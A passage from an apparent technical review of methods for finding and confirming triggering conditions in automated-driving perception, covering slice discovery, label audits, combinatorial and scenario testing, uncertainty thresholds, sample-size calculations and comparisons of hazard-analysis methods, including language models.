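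The engineers also found cases where the assumptions failed. The clustering missed a group of people with horses, which one engineer spotted by eye on a plot of the person detector's errors. The tool attributed one group of a dog detector's errors to towels and pillows being mistaken for dogs, but the towels and pillows had more likely hidden part of the dog. It also misinterpreted a group of very small chairs because the language model gave little weight to size.

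One engineer suspected that the detector struggled in snow and ran a text search for snow over its errors. The resulting group had five false detections and eight misses. Its precision (the share of reported cars that were real) was 0.38 and its recall (the share of real cars that the detector found) was 0.27, which imply only three correct detections. The text search covers only errors, and the tool adds correct detections only if they resemble those errors, so the group may leave out snowy scenes that the detector handled well. Testing on new images of cars in snow, chosen without regard to how the detector performs on them, would avoid this bias.

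### How often a described group proves real

Researchers can test a search method by planting a weakness in a model and checking whether the method finds it. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. In each test, a model did badly on a known group of inputs because the group was rare in the training data, a misleading feature correlated with the right answer, or many of the group's labels were wrong. Their method identified 36 per cent of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and missed the rest even though the data contained them. It named the group exactly in 35 per cent of the tests.

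A convincing description can also be false. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 participants groups of images from two slice-discovery methods and, for comparison, random sets of errors. The participants wrote 180 hypotheses about where an object-recognition model did badly. The researchers then tested each hypothesis by measuring the model's accuracy on up to 40 new images that matched it.

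People formed correct hypotheses more often with the slice-discovery methods than with random errors. But whether a hypothesis was correct had no significant association with how many images in the group matched it. For example, twenty misses in a group can all show snow even though the model succeeds on most other snowy images. People also often described the same group differently, so a team that accepts the first plausible description may collect the wrong data.

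The new sample also has to be large enough to confirm the gap. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 70 per cent, its measured accuracy on 40 images has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A sample of that size can reliably confirm a gap of 20 points but not one of 5.

### Describing the images before looking for errors

Many recent methods reverse the order by first tagging every image or object with attributes and then looking for combinations of tags with high error rates. Every group has a description from the start, but the search can find only groups that the tags can describe.

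In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) had a GPT model choose attributes and tags for the KITTI driving images, including background and picture quality. They then searched combinations of three tags that covered at least ten examples. A combination counted as an error slice if the average overlap between predicted and true boxes was at least 0.2 below the detector's overall average. They found 4,808 such slices for YOLOv8 and 2,014 for CO-DINO, which had the fewest of the four detectors tested.

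These are not thousands of separate triggering conditions, because one occluded pedestrian can belong to many combinations and some combinations will look bad by chance. If the overlap has a standard deviation of 0.3 across objects, the average of ten objects has a standard error of 0.095, and about 2 per cent of groups that size would fall at least 0.2 below the overall average by chance alone.

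The worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86 per cent on average across the four detectors, compared with 31 per cent across three image classifiers. Chen and colleagues attribute the detectors' shared failures to the difficulty of the task, such as detecting partly hidden objects. A condition found with one detector is therefore worth testing on its successor. Chen and colleagues also used the slices to choose 500 extra training images for a detector. These images raised its score from 0.651 to 0.683, while 500 random images raised it to only 0.655.

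Automatic tags contain mistakes, and these mistakes can hide a weakness. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, tag pedestrians with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They check 60 examples of each tag by hand and use the results to correct the error rates. If *e*₁ is the error rate among tagged objects, *e*₀ the rate among untagged ones, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the shares of those two decisions that are right, the corrected error rate is

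(*e*₁*p*₀ − *e*₀(1 − *p*₁)) / (*p*₁ + *p*₀ − 1)

Suppose a detector misses 20 per cent of the pedestrians tagged "dark clothes" and 8 per cent of the rest. If 70 per cent of the tagged pedestrians are actually wearing dark clothes and 90 per cent of the untagged ones are not, the corrected miss rate for pedestrians in dark clothes is (0.18 − 0.024) / 0.6, or 26 per cent. The corrected rate for pedestrians in other clothes is 6 per cent, so wrong tags had reduced a gap of 20 percentage points to 12.

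The correction assumes that the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. For instance, both networks could make mistakes on a dark, blurred figure.

They removed small pedestrians because their low resolution would have dominated the search. On BDD100k, a large set of driving images, a detector missed about 6 per cent of pedestrians overall but an estimated 22 per cent in one group that made up 14 per cent of the pedestrians. For a segmentation network on the Cityscapes street images, the corresponding rates were about 1.5 and 10.5 per cent. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak groups. All three were on the predefined list of attributes, which did not include costumes.

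Simple tags also capture relations between objects poorly. The tags "bicycle" and "occluded", for example, do not record that the rider's body hides the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses whole phrases. A language model proposes phrases, some from its general knowledge and some from captions of the dataset. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits a phrase, and the method keeps the phrase if errors become more common as the score rises.

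To test this, three computer-vision researchers examined the errors of several models on more than 12,000 images from KITTI and two other datasets. They defined 21 weak groups for object detection, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person and rubbish containers that look like trucks. The new method produced 102 descriptions. A language model judged that 74 per cent of the descriptions matched one of the researchers' groups, and that the descriptions covered 90 per cent of those groups. For Chen and colleagues' method, which produced 3,666 tag combinations, the figures were 36 and 71 per cent.

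These results overstate how well both methods would work on a real detector, because Zhang and colleagues removed every error outside the defined groups. Unrelated errors would make the groups harder to find. In the benchmark, most of the good phrases came from general knowledge. Measured by the share of the ten best-matching examples that belong to the right group, phrases from general knowledge scored 0.62, phrases from the dataset scored 0.21, and both together scored 0.73. Much of the search therefore resembled a guideword analysis by a language model, except that the method checked each idea against the detector's actual errors.

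Even a confirmed phrase may describe something that occurs alongside the cause rather than the cause itself. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that several slice-discovery methods do not explain why the model fails on a group. It builds the search into networks that compute human-readable concepts as an intermediate step. This ties the explanation to the model's decision, but the method requires a network of that kind.

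### Covering combinations without looking at the model

Developers can also choose test images before they run the model. This is the usual baseline for an adaptive search, and it guards against a dataset that lacks whole combinations of conditions. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Three attributes with three values each already give 3³ = 27, but nine images can include every pair of values:

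| | Dry | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Day** | Adult | Child | Cyclist |
| **Dusk** | Child | Cyclist | Adult |
| **Night** | Cyclist | Adult | Child |

Rain appears once with each kind of light and once with each kind of road user, and the same is true of every other value. The set still leaves out 18 of the 27 full combinations, including a child at night in the rain.

The saving grows with the number of attributes. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, described a child crossing at a junction with ten attributes, such as time of day, haze and contrast with the background. After they excluded impossible cases, 9,216 combinations remained:

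| What the set must include | Test cases |
|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 21 |
| Every group of three values | 73 |
| Every group of four values | 210 |
| Every full combination | 9,216 |

In their experiment, 21 random test cases missed about 28 of the 321 pairs, and 50 missed about three. They also checked which pairs of object classes occurred together or apart in Cityscapes. The training images covered 89.8 per cent of the possible pairs and the validation images 82.9 per cent. Most of the gaps in the training images involved technical labels, such as the outline of the recording car, so the training figure is a poor measure of missing road scenes.

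Pairwise testing comes from conventional software, where case studies found that many faults depend on one input or on two together. Unlike a faulty hand-written rule, a neural network may recognise one child in fog and miss the next. If it misses one in ten, a single image has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the weakness, and testers need 29 images to raise that chance to 95 per cent. A set with 29 images for each of the 21 cases would contain 609 images, which is still manageable.

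### Generating images of rare combinations

Real photographs of a rare combination of attributes may not exist in any dataset. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate images of such combinations. Analysts list attributes and their values, and a program inserts each chosen combination into a sentence. Stable Diffusion produces several images for each sentence, and the method ranks the combinations by the tested classifier's confidence in the correct answer, lowest first.

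For minivans, the attributes were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. The team tested 1,230 of them, enough to cover every combination of three attribute values, using 16 generated pictures for each. One of the worst combinations was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. An older classifier, VGG16, labelled 25 per cent of these pictures as snowploughs, while a newer one, ConvNeXt-B, mislabelled 1 per cent this way. ConvNeXt-B recognised the minivans in the same pictures, so the generator had probably drawn them correctly.

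Changing only one attribute did not mislead a third classifier, but the full combination led it to label 300 of 1,000 pictures as snowploughs. A test set that covered only pairs of attributes could easily have missed this error. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowploughs are more often orange and in snow, and that a rear view hides the plough.

They then found 16 real photographs that fitted the description. Each classifier mistook six to eight of them for snowploughs. ConvNeXt-B made six of these errors, far more than its results on the generated pictures had suggested. The condition therefore also causes errors on real photographs, although 16 hand-picked examples cannot give a reliable error rate.

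In a separate trial, the team planted errors in a car-and-truck classifier, each time for one of 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car. With 16 or more pictures per combination, the method ranked the planted one at or near the top. This is much better than *Domino*'s 36 per cent, but the task was easier because the planted combination was always on the list of candidates.

The method can report a false weakness when the generator draws the wrong object, and it will miss a real one when the generator cannot draw the group. It also cannot find failures that are hard to express in words, such as a particular geometric arrangement. It would test for a pedestrian in a dinosaur suit only if someone put costumes on the list. That description would also provide the label, since whoever writes it has already decided that the figure is a pedestrian.

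### When the label is missing or wrong

Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, adopt a definition of testing that includes knowledge of an ideal result. Slice discovery takes that ideal result from the labels. The table shows what happens when a person in a dinosaur suit appears in the test images:

| Label in the data | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports nothing |
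|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Correct | Counts as a miss, which the search can find |
| No label | Counts as a false detection | Counts as correct |

If labellers skipped a person in a costume, a detector that also misses the person is scored as correct, and the search won't find the error. A detector that recognises the person is scored as making a false detection. The search may then report people in costumes as a common cause of false detections, and developers who retrain on that finding will teach the detector to ignore them.

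Reviewing apparent errors before retraining is therefore a simple form of label audit. Engineers in Yan and colleagues' study found several labelling problems this way. Looking at the airport group, one remarked, "The model is identifying a car, but the labeler did not." Another found trucks labelled as cars, and a third thought inconsistent labels for couches explained many of the chair detector's false detections. The search gathered the suspicious cases, but people had to decide whether the model or the label was wrong.

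Such audits take a lot of manual work. For Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, annotators spent 1,500 hours checking errors against the defined groups and correcting the boxes and outlines. They reviewed only cases relevant to those groups, not every object in the images.

Developers can also give the same images to several labellers who do not see one another's answers. If half of them call the costumed figure a pedestrian and half do not, the labelling guide probably lacks a rule for such cases. Poor visibility can also cause disagreement, so the developers should repeat the question with a clear close-up. If the labellers still disagree, the guide's definition of a pedestrian is unclear.

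Agreement between labellers or between detectors is weaker evidence. The labellers of Mapillary Vistas marked nearly all pickups as cars, against the written rules, so any two of them would probably have agreed on the wrong label. Detectors trained on the same labels can share the same mistake. The 86 per cent overlap among the four detectors on KITTI fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that the scenes were difficult. Faulty labels could also have contributed, because all four detectors were checked against the same labels.

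Comparing models reveals more when they were trained on datasets with different labelling rules. If one detector reports pickups as trucks and another as cars, developers can check which rule the automated vehicle needs. Comparing camera models won't reveal an object that every labeller skipped and every model ignores, but a different sensor can detect some of these objects. The road sweeper's lidar, for example, detected people whom its camera had failed to recognise. Developers could review every unlabelled solid object that a lidar measures in the car's path.

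## Testing whether a suspected condition really triggers a failure

If an engineer suspects that low sun will blind a camera, low sun is only a potential triggering condition until a test shows that adding it makes the vehicle behave hazardously. A trained detector has no readable rules, so testers have to measure its response to each suspected condition. Expert ratings are a poor substitute for this testing. For example, Xing and colleagues' road sweeper handled a low-reflectivity carton that experts had rated as dangerous.

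### Adding one condition at rising intensity

Testers first run a nominal scenario in good conditions and check that the vehicle handles it. They then add one condition, repeat the run and compare a measure such as the time to collision. If the result is outside limits set in advance, the added condition is the likely cause. Testers can then repeat the run with the condition at increasing intensity to find the threshold at which the result goes outside those limits.

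Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, planned such tests for a mobile robot that uses four lidars and brakes when an object comes too close. The nominal scenario is a dry road in clear weather with a stationary object at the end. They expected that heavy snow could hide the object until the robot was too close to stop, or could itself register as an object and make the robot brake unnecessarily. Testing the effect of snow therefore requires runs both with and without an obstacle.

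Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, report measured results for speeds of up to 80 km/h. They shortened the lidar's range in steps by deleting all points beyond a set distance:

| Lidar range | Share of runs with a collision | Assumed probability of this level or worse | Calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
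| 80 m | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 m | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 45 m | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 30 m | 0.66 | 0.050 | 0.00040 |
| 20 m | 1 | 0.018 | 0.00070 |
| 15 m | 1 | 0.007 | 0.00026 |

The visibility threshold lies between 45 and 30 metres. With cautious assumptions about acceleration and braking, the study's safe-distance rule gives about 81 metres at 80 km/h, so calculation alone would have put the threshold much too high. A verbal label would have been too coarse, because the study's worst visibility band, 0 to 61 metres, includes both a range with no collisions and one where every run ended in a collision.

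The risk column is the collision rate multiplied by the assumed probability and a severity factor. Risk peaks at 20 metres, but this peak is less certain than the threshold. The probabilities fall by exactly the same factor at each level, so they appear to come from a formula rather than weather records.

The threshold also depends on which outcome testers count. When the team added random noise points to the lidar data, hazardous behaviour began at a density of 0.75 per cent, but collisions began only at 5.97 per cent.

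Deleting distant points imitates an effect that snow and fog might have. The test confirms that a range of 30 metres is dangerous for this system, but developers need a separate measurement with real sensors to find out whether snow ever shortens the range that much. Zendel (2023), in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, took this step for some entries on a list of 136 camera and lidar hazards. He looked for recorded scenes in which both sensors failed and measured specific hazards in a laboratory.

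### Starting from a scenario the car has passed

In *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles*, Zhu, Philipp and Howar (2025) add conditions only to scenarios that the driving software has already passed. Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), shows why with the example of a car that follows a cyclist too closely in the rain. If testers have never run the scenario in dry weather, they cannot tell whether the rain or the cyclist caused the problem.

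The added condition must fit the scenario and leave the other road users' behaviour unchanged. In one example, the test car follows another vehicle on a road with one lane in each direction. Zhu rejected roadworks in the lane because they would block the vehicle in front, and a hidden right-of-way sign because the scenario has no sign. Zhu accepted an oncoming vehicle that overtakes a stationary one. Of 192 pairings of 12 conditions with 16 scenarios, 94 passed these checks.

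The team then ran the overtaking case in simulation with Apollo, the open-source driving program. Apollo passed the original scenario. The test car started 50 metres along the road, and the team varied the oncoming vehicle's starting position and speed:

| Starting position | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 190 m | 9 m/s | Stopped with 16.3 m to spare |
| 190 m | 11.1 m/s | Stopped with 5.6 m to spare |
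| 210 m | 11.1 m/s | Collision |

Starting the oncoming vehicle farther away made the outcome worse. Both vehicles drove for longer before the overtaking began, so the gap between them was smaller by then. Assuming the test car kept its initial speed, the gap was about 80 metres in the near miss and 70 metres in the collision. Testers who assumed that a greater starting distance is always safer would have stopped before finding the collision.

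Apollo reacted late in all three runs because it braked only when the other vehicle's predicted path entered its own driving area. Only the first run left enough room to make up for the delay, and the other two ended in a near miss and a collision. Because the result depends so strongly on the chosen values, Zhu treats one failed test as confirming a triggering condition, but does not treat a series of passes as ruling it out. A condition that passes stays in the catalogue, with a lower priority or new parameter values for the next round. Testers also record the software version with every result, which is especially important for a detector that developers will retrain.

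Apollo received perfect information about its surroundings, so these runs could reveal weaknesses only in prediction and planning. The same procedure can test learned perception if the detector processes simulated sensor data during the run, but the result then depends on how realistic those data are.

### Real sensors on a test track

Perez, Aparicio and colleagues made similar comparisons using a production camera and radar in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, now adds variations such as darkness to its standard crash-avoidance tests. Darkness greatly reduced the camera's detection rate and accuracy but barely affected the radar.

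Another variation changed the target's heading. Euro NCAP intends this change to test control logic, but it also lowered the camera's detection rate at 100 to 150 metres. A single change to a scenario can therefore affect both perception and control, and testers need to record the sensor's output to tell which caused a failure.

The team did not test changes in the target's appearance. Developers train detectors on real people and vehicles, but test tracks use dummies, so a detector may not respond to an altered dummy as it would to a real person or vehicle altered the same way. If a car hit a dummy in a dinosaur suit, testers would not know whether it would also hit a person in the suit.

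### Moving an uncertainty threshold to another condition

Recordings from public roads show real objects, but testers cannot add real rain to them, so they have to compare recordings made in different conditions. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), Patel and Jung did this for lidar detection of cars, using the public driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes.

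They trained an ensemble of four neural networks on each dataset. A detection counts only if at least three of the networks contribute a box. Its uncertainty is measured either by how much the boxes disagree or by how low the networks' average confidence is. The detector rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold and passes the rest to the planner.

The performance target is a limit *a* on the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over frames. Patel and Jung chose each threshold with a method that guarantees the target with 95 per cent probability, but only for data like those used to choose it. They then applied the same threshold in another condition, moving from near to far, from clear weather to rain, from one dataset to the other, and in each reverse direction. For each move, they calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average share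 of wrong detections:

| Outcome | Confidence interval | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Entirely at or below the limit | Developers can use the threshold if enough real cars still reach the planner |
| Not applicable | Entirely above the limit | They choose another threshold, restrict the operational design domain or add a safeguard |
| Not determined | Extends to both sides of the limit | They record more data and treat the condition as unverified |

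When Patel and Jung counted every frame as an independent observation, 168 of 240 results were classed as either "applicable" or "not applicable". They repeated each test on five random divisions of the data. At a limit of 0.01, the threshold based on box disagreement failed on all five when they moved it from nuScenes to KITTI. They used this move as a control because it changes the sensor, the location and the trained detector together. Some moves between near and far also failed, on one or three of the five divisions, but no move between clear weather and rain failed.

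At a looser limit of 0.1, used only for exploration, moves into far distance and into rain failed on at least four of five divisions for at least one uncertainty measure. The reverse moves passed on all five.

Rain caused failures only at the looser limit because, wherever a transferred threshold met the limit of 0.01, it did so by rejecting at least 71 per cent of correct detections. A detector that reports few objects makes few false reports. Patel and Jung therefore want a second target, for missed objects.

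Frames from one recording are not independent, because they show the same cars on the same road half a second apart or less. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, only 5 of the 240 results were decided, all of them as applicable, on nuScenes, at the exploratory limit of 0.1. Neither dataset was large enough to show that any actual target was met, and no move produced a demonstrated failure.

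The frame-level failures are still a reason to investigate, because they recurred when Patel and Jung counted frames but kept each recording entirely in one part of the data. However, the results do not confirm rain or distance as a triggering condition, because tracking, fusion and planning could prevent hazardous behaviour.

### Why a standard score missed the change in rain

Developers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means every wrong detection has higher uncertainty than every correct one.

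For the confidence-based measure, AUROC rose slightly from 0.844 in clear weather to 0.856 in rain. But with the threshold chosen in clear weather at the 0.1 limit, the average share of wrong detections per frame rose from 9 to 17 per cent. The main reason is that wrong detections made up 42 per cent of all detections before rejection in rain, compared with 33 per cent in clear weather. AUROC does not depend on this proportion.

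Suppose the detector accepts 80 per cent of correct detections and 22 per cent of wrong ones in both kinds of weather. Out of 1,000 detections in each:

| | Clear | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections accepted | 536 of 670 | 464 of 580 |
| Wrong detections accepted | 73 of 330 | 92 of 420 |
| Wrong share of accepted detections | 12% | 17% |

The measure separates correct from wrong detections equally well in both columns, but the share of wrong detections rises by about as much as Patel and Jung found when they pooled all accepted detections. The average share per frame rose even more because the wrong detections were spread differently over the frames. A frame counts as 100 per cent wrong if its only accepted detection is wrong, but as 10 per cent wrong if one of its ten accepted detections is wrong.

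The rain recordings came from only 24 scenes, which also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not be the cause. AUROC can also be misleading. It rose from 0.749 on nuScenes to 0.905 on KITTI, but uncertainty values were generally lower on KITTI, so the old threshold let through about 25 per cent of wrong detections instead of 8 per cent.

### How many independent recordings a pass requires

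Suppose each recording either contains an accepted wrong detection or does not, and the true share that do is just above the limit *a*. The probability that *n* independent recordings all happen to be free of errors is then about (1 − *a*)ⁿ. To keep the probability of wrongly declaring a pass at or below *d*, developers need

*n* ≥ ln(*d*) / ln(1 − *a*)

With *d* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.1, this is 2.996 / 0.1054 = 28.4, so they need 29 recordings. With *a* = 0.01, they need 299.

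Patel and Jung use the same formula but apply it twice. Choosing a threshold has an error probability of *d*. Testing it uses *d*/2, because the confidence interval can be wrong in either direction and each direction gets half the allowance. The two steps also need separate recordings:

| Limit *a* | Recordings to choose a threshold | Recordings to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 368 |
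| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3,688 |

The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, and each part of the divided data contained only 9 to 12 scenes with rain. KITTI has 45 validation drives. Both totals are below 299, and the rain scenes number fewer than even 29.

These numbers are minimums that assume no errors. In a pass/fail count, a single failure raises the number needed from 299 to 473. Showing that a detector exceeds the limit can take far fewer recordings if many of its accepted detections are wrong.

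Developers can work out the minimum number of recordings before they start, and they can seek out rain instead of waiting for it. Rare objects are harder to sample because filming one person in one dinosaur suit 368 times on the same street, for example, would not give 368 independent recordings.

### Conditions that are dangerous only together

Tests that add one condition at a time cannot reveal conditions that are harmless alone but hazardous in combination. ISO 21448's definition of a triggering condition allows for several conditions that gradually lead to hazardous behaviour.

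*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) treats heavy snow at night as two conditions, each with its own numerical limits. Snow reduces visibility and multiplies road friction by 0.8, while night reduces light to below 1 lux. If both conditions limit the same quantity, the tool uses the stricter value.

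The car from the earlier examples shows how such effects can combine. It travels at 20 m/s, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² on a dry road, or 4.8 m/s² with the friction factor for snow. Suppose it detects a pedestrian at 60 metres by day and 50 metres at night, and ignore the effect of snow on visibility:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| **Dry road** | Stops with 17 m to spare | Stops with 7 m to spare |
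| **Snowy road** | Stops with 8 m to spare | Hits the pedestrian at 4 m/s |

Engineers can calculate this interaction because both conditions reduce the same stopping margin, but they cannot calculate how two changes to an image will combine inside a neural network. For example, Metzen and colleagues found that a classifier mistook a minivan for a snowplough only when several attributes occurred together.

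A test of production cars also hints at an interaction. Spivey (2024) and co-authors at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, tested automatic braking in three cars at 40 km/h, using a dummy that crossed the road in four kinds of clothing under three levels of lighting. Zino (2025), in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, reports that a Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and a Mazda in 88 per cent. Neither car slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips. Without such a test, analysts might have listed dark clothing as the danger and reflective clothing as the remedy.

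The third car, a Subaru, failed to avoid the dummy only once, when the dummy wore reflective strips in 10 lux lighting (Carrier Management, 2025). It stopped for the dummy with strips at the other light levels and with other clothing at 10 lux. An interaction between clothing and lighting would produce this pattern, but a single failure could also be chance, so testers would need to repeat that combination many times.

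Testing combinations of conditions quickly uses up a test budget. In an example from Zhu, developers have 5,000 nominal scenarios and 100 conditions, each of which applies to 50 scenarios. That makes 10,000 test cases, 5,000 nominal and 5,000 with one condition added, so a budget of a million runs allows 100 runs per case. But 100 conditions form 4,950 pairs. If each pair also applied to 50 scenarios, there would be 247,500 more cases, and the same budget would allow only about four runs per case. If the runs are independent random samples, 100 passes with no failures give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent, whereas four passes give the same confidence only that it is below about 53 per cent.

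Developers need fewer runs if they choose combinations systematically. BMW's safety framework for its first level 3 system includes design of experiments, the statistical planning of tests (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*). Pairwise test sets cover many pairs in each run, but they give up the clean comparison with a nominal scenario. If a run with ten added conditions fails, any of its 45 pairs could be responsible. In a simulator or on a track, but not with recorded data, testers can remove the conditions one at a time to find which ones the failure depends on.

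## How complete and repeatable the resulting lists are

Tests can confirm or reject only the conditions that somebody has listed. To see what a list leaves out, researchers have compared it with lists from another method, another analyst or a language model. Developers can also use how often the known conditions recur to estimate how much remains unlisted.

### Two methods on one system

Two researchers analysed the same forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One used STPA, and the other used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each part of a system could fail, why, and with what effect. They had the same documents and as much time as they wanted, and the FMEA analyst did not see the STPA results.

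STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. The researchers counted 30 different hazards altogether, but their published summary divides them differently from their own row-by-row comparison:

| Found by | Published summary | Row-by-row comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 13 | 11 |
| STPA only | 9 | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

The two versions differ because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each. A reviewer also found a match the first comparison had missed. The measured overlap therefore depends on how finely each analyst divides the hazards and who decides which ones match.

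By the second count, STPA missed 8 of the 30 hazards and FMEA missed 11. Each method had only one analyst, so the difference may come from the analysts rather than the methods. Both methods found software errors, which weakens the claim that FMEA cannot find them. STPA gave more detailed causes, but none of them was a condition on the road. For a wrong object-detection signal, for example, the analyst listed malfunctioning sensors and corrupted or delayed messages, but not low sun in a working camera.

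In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun, Li and Zio (2021) compared four methods for automatic emergency braking. FRAM, which has not yet been mentioned here, examines how ordinary variations in a system's functions can combine. The comparison used a theory of why people accept and use a technology, so it addresses whether engineers would adopt a method rather than how many real hazards the method would find. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates STPA above functional hazard analysis, based on the analysis process, the treatment of interactions and the criteria for requirements.

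None of these comparisons checked results against failures that occurred later, so none measured a detection rate, which is the share of real triggering conditions that a method finds. Calculating that rate requires a set of conditions known to be real. A count of hazards can't replace it, because the count can include hazards that never occur. Researchers on slice discovery created a known set by planting weaknesses in trained models, then counted how many a search recovered. A similar test would work for hand-written logic. Evaluators could remove a rule from a planner and record which teams notice.

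These comparisons also provide little evidence about learned perception. The closest equivalent is Adee's work on a lidar detector, in which recorded misses suggested traffic density as a cause, which the experts' first diagram had omitted. One expert list was therefore incomplete, but the work does not establish what share of the real causes either the experts or the recorded misses revealed. Adee lists completeness and rare events among the limitations of the approach.

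### Would a second team find the same conditions?

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees for the same system. (A fault tree traces an accident back to combinations of causes.) Siddique considers this disagreement legitimate because engineers break a system down differently and have seen different things go wrong. The prediction is plausible, but Siddique did not measure it. The researchers who compared STPA and FMEA suggested repeating the comparison with teams of three or four analysts, each team using one method, to study the effects of teamwork. Several teams would have to use each method to separate its effect from that of the people.

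Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, assembled 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial projects under ISO 26262, the standard for faults. Two safety engineers reviewed each one independently and agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations. The engineers had trained on the same definitions and edge cases and were checking existing entries. Two teams compiling lists from scratch would probably agree less often, because that task is harder.

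Language models make analyses easy to repeat. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had models from five vendors carry out STPA on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing controller for a drone. Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o produced 45. The count varied far less when the team repeated the analyses with different random seeds for four of the models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation of the count was at most 12 per cent of its mean.

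Repeated analyses can produce a similar number of items each time but different items. Tetteh and colleagues also had two models analyse the team's own STPA tool, three times under each of five sets of instructions. They checked which of 29 safety principles came up each time and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The longest instructions gave the steadiest count of unsafe control actions, which varied by 2.4 per cent, but the lowest kappa, 0.54. Another set had the highest kappa, 0.82, although its count varied by 14.6 per cent.

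Measuring agreement is difficult because two analysts can describe the same danger in different words. The tool originally compared identifiers, and it reported total disagreement when two models used synonyms for the same controller. Its replacement divides the number of words two entries share by the number of different words in both, ignoring common words such as "the", and accepts a match above 0.4. Take these two entries:

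- The controller does not brake for a pedestrian.
- Brake command missing when a person is ahead.

They share one significant word out of seven, a score of 0.14, so the tool would treat them as different. When Tetteh and colleagues used a neural network to compare meanings instead, the match rate rose by 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. Any published figure for overlap between two lists therefore needs to include the matching rule.

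The team also withdrew a result from an early run suggesting that the tool covered all the principles for governing AI tools only under the strongest instructions. The effect disappeared when the team repeated the test with fixed settings, and the models covered more of these principles with no special instructions.

### Language models as analysts

How well a language model seems to perform depends heavily on the scoring method. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same piping diagram of an industrial process and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. The two scores can differ this much because a sentence can closely resemble the expert's and still get the cause backwards. Gemini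 wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet, of which at most about 13 could have been valid.

Wu and colleagues tested nine newer language models, including GPT-5.5, on cases in which a car unexpectedly produces drive force. Another language model scored the answers against the engineers' texts, and its scores correlated strongly with those of certified engineers on 180 answers. The nine models were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk, but the best score for the chain of events leading to the accident was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

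The models often left out bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic, which are the details that matter most in a search for triggering conditions. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a "straight urban road" and gave no distance. The penalty for this mismatch was partly unfair, because the published summary of the scenario mentions the distance but no slope, although the model did invent the straight road.

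They were also weak at classifying risk. ISO 26262 assigns each hazardous event a class that determines how strict the safety requirements must be. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight. A program with a few simple rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning increased the share of safety-relevant cases that they wrongly left to ordinary quality management, a serious error, from 14.9 to 41 per cent.

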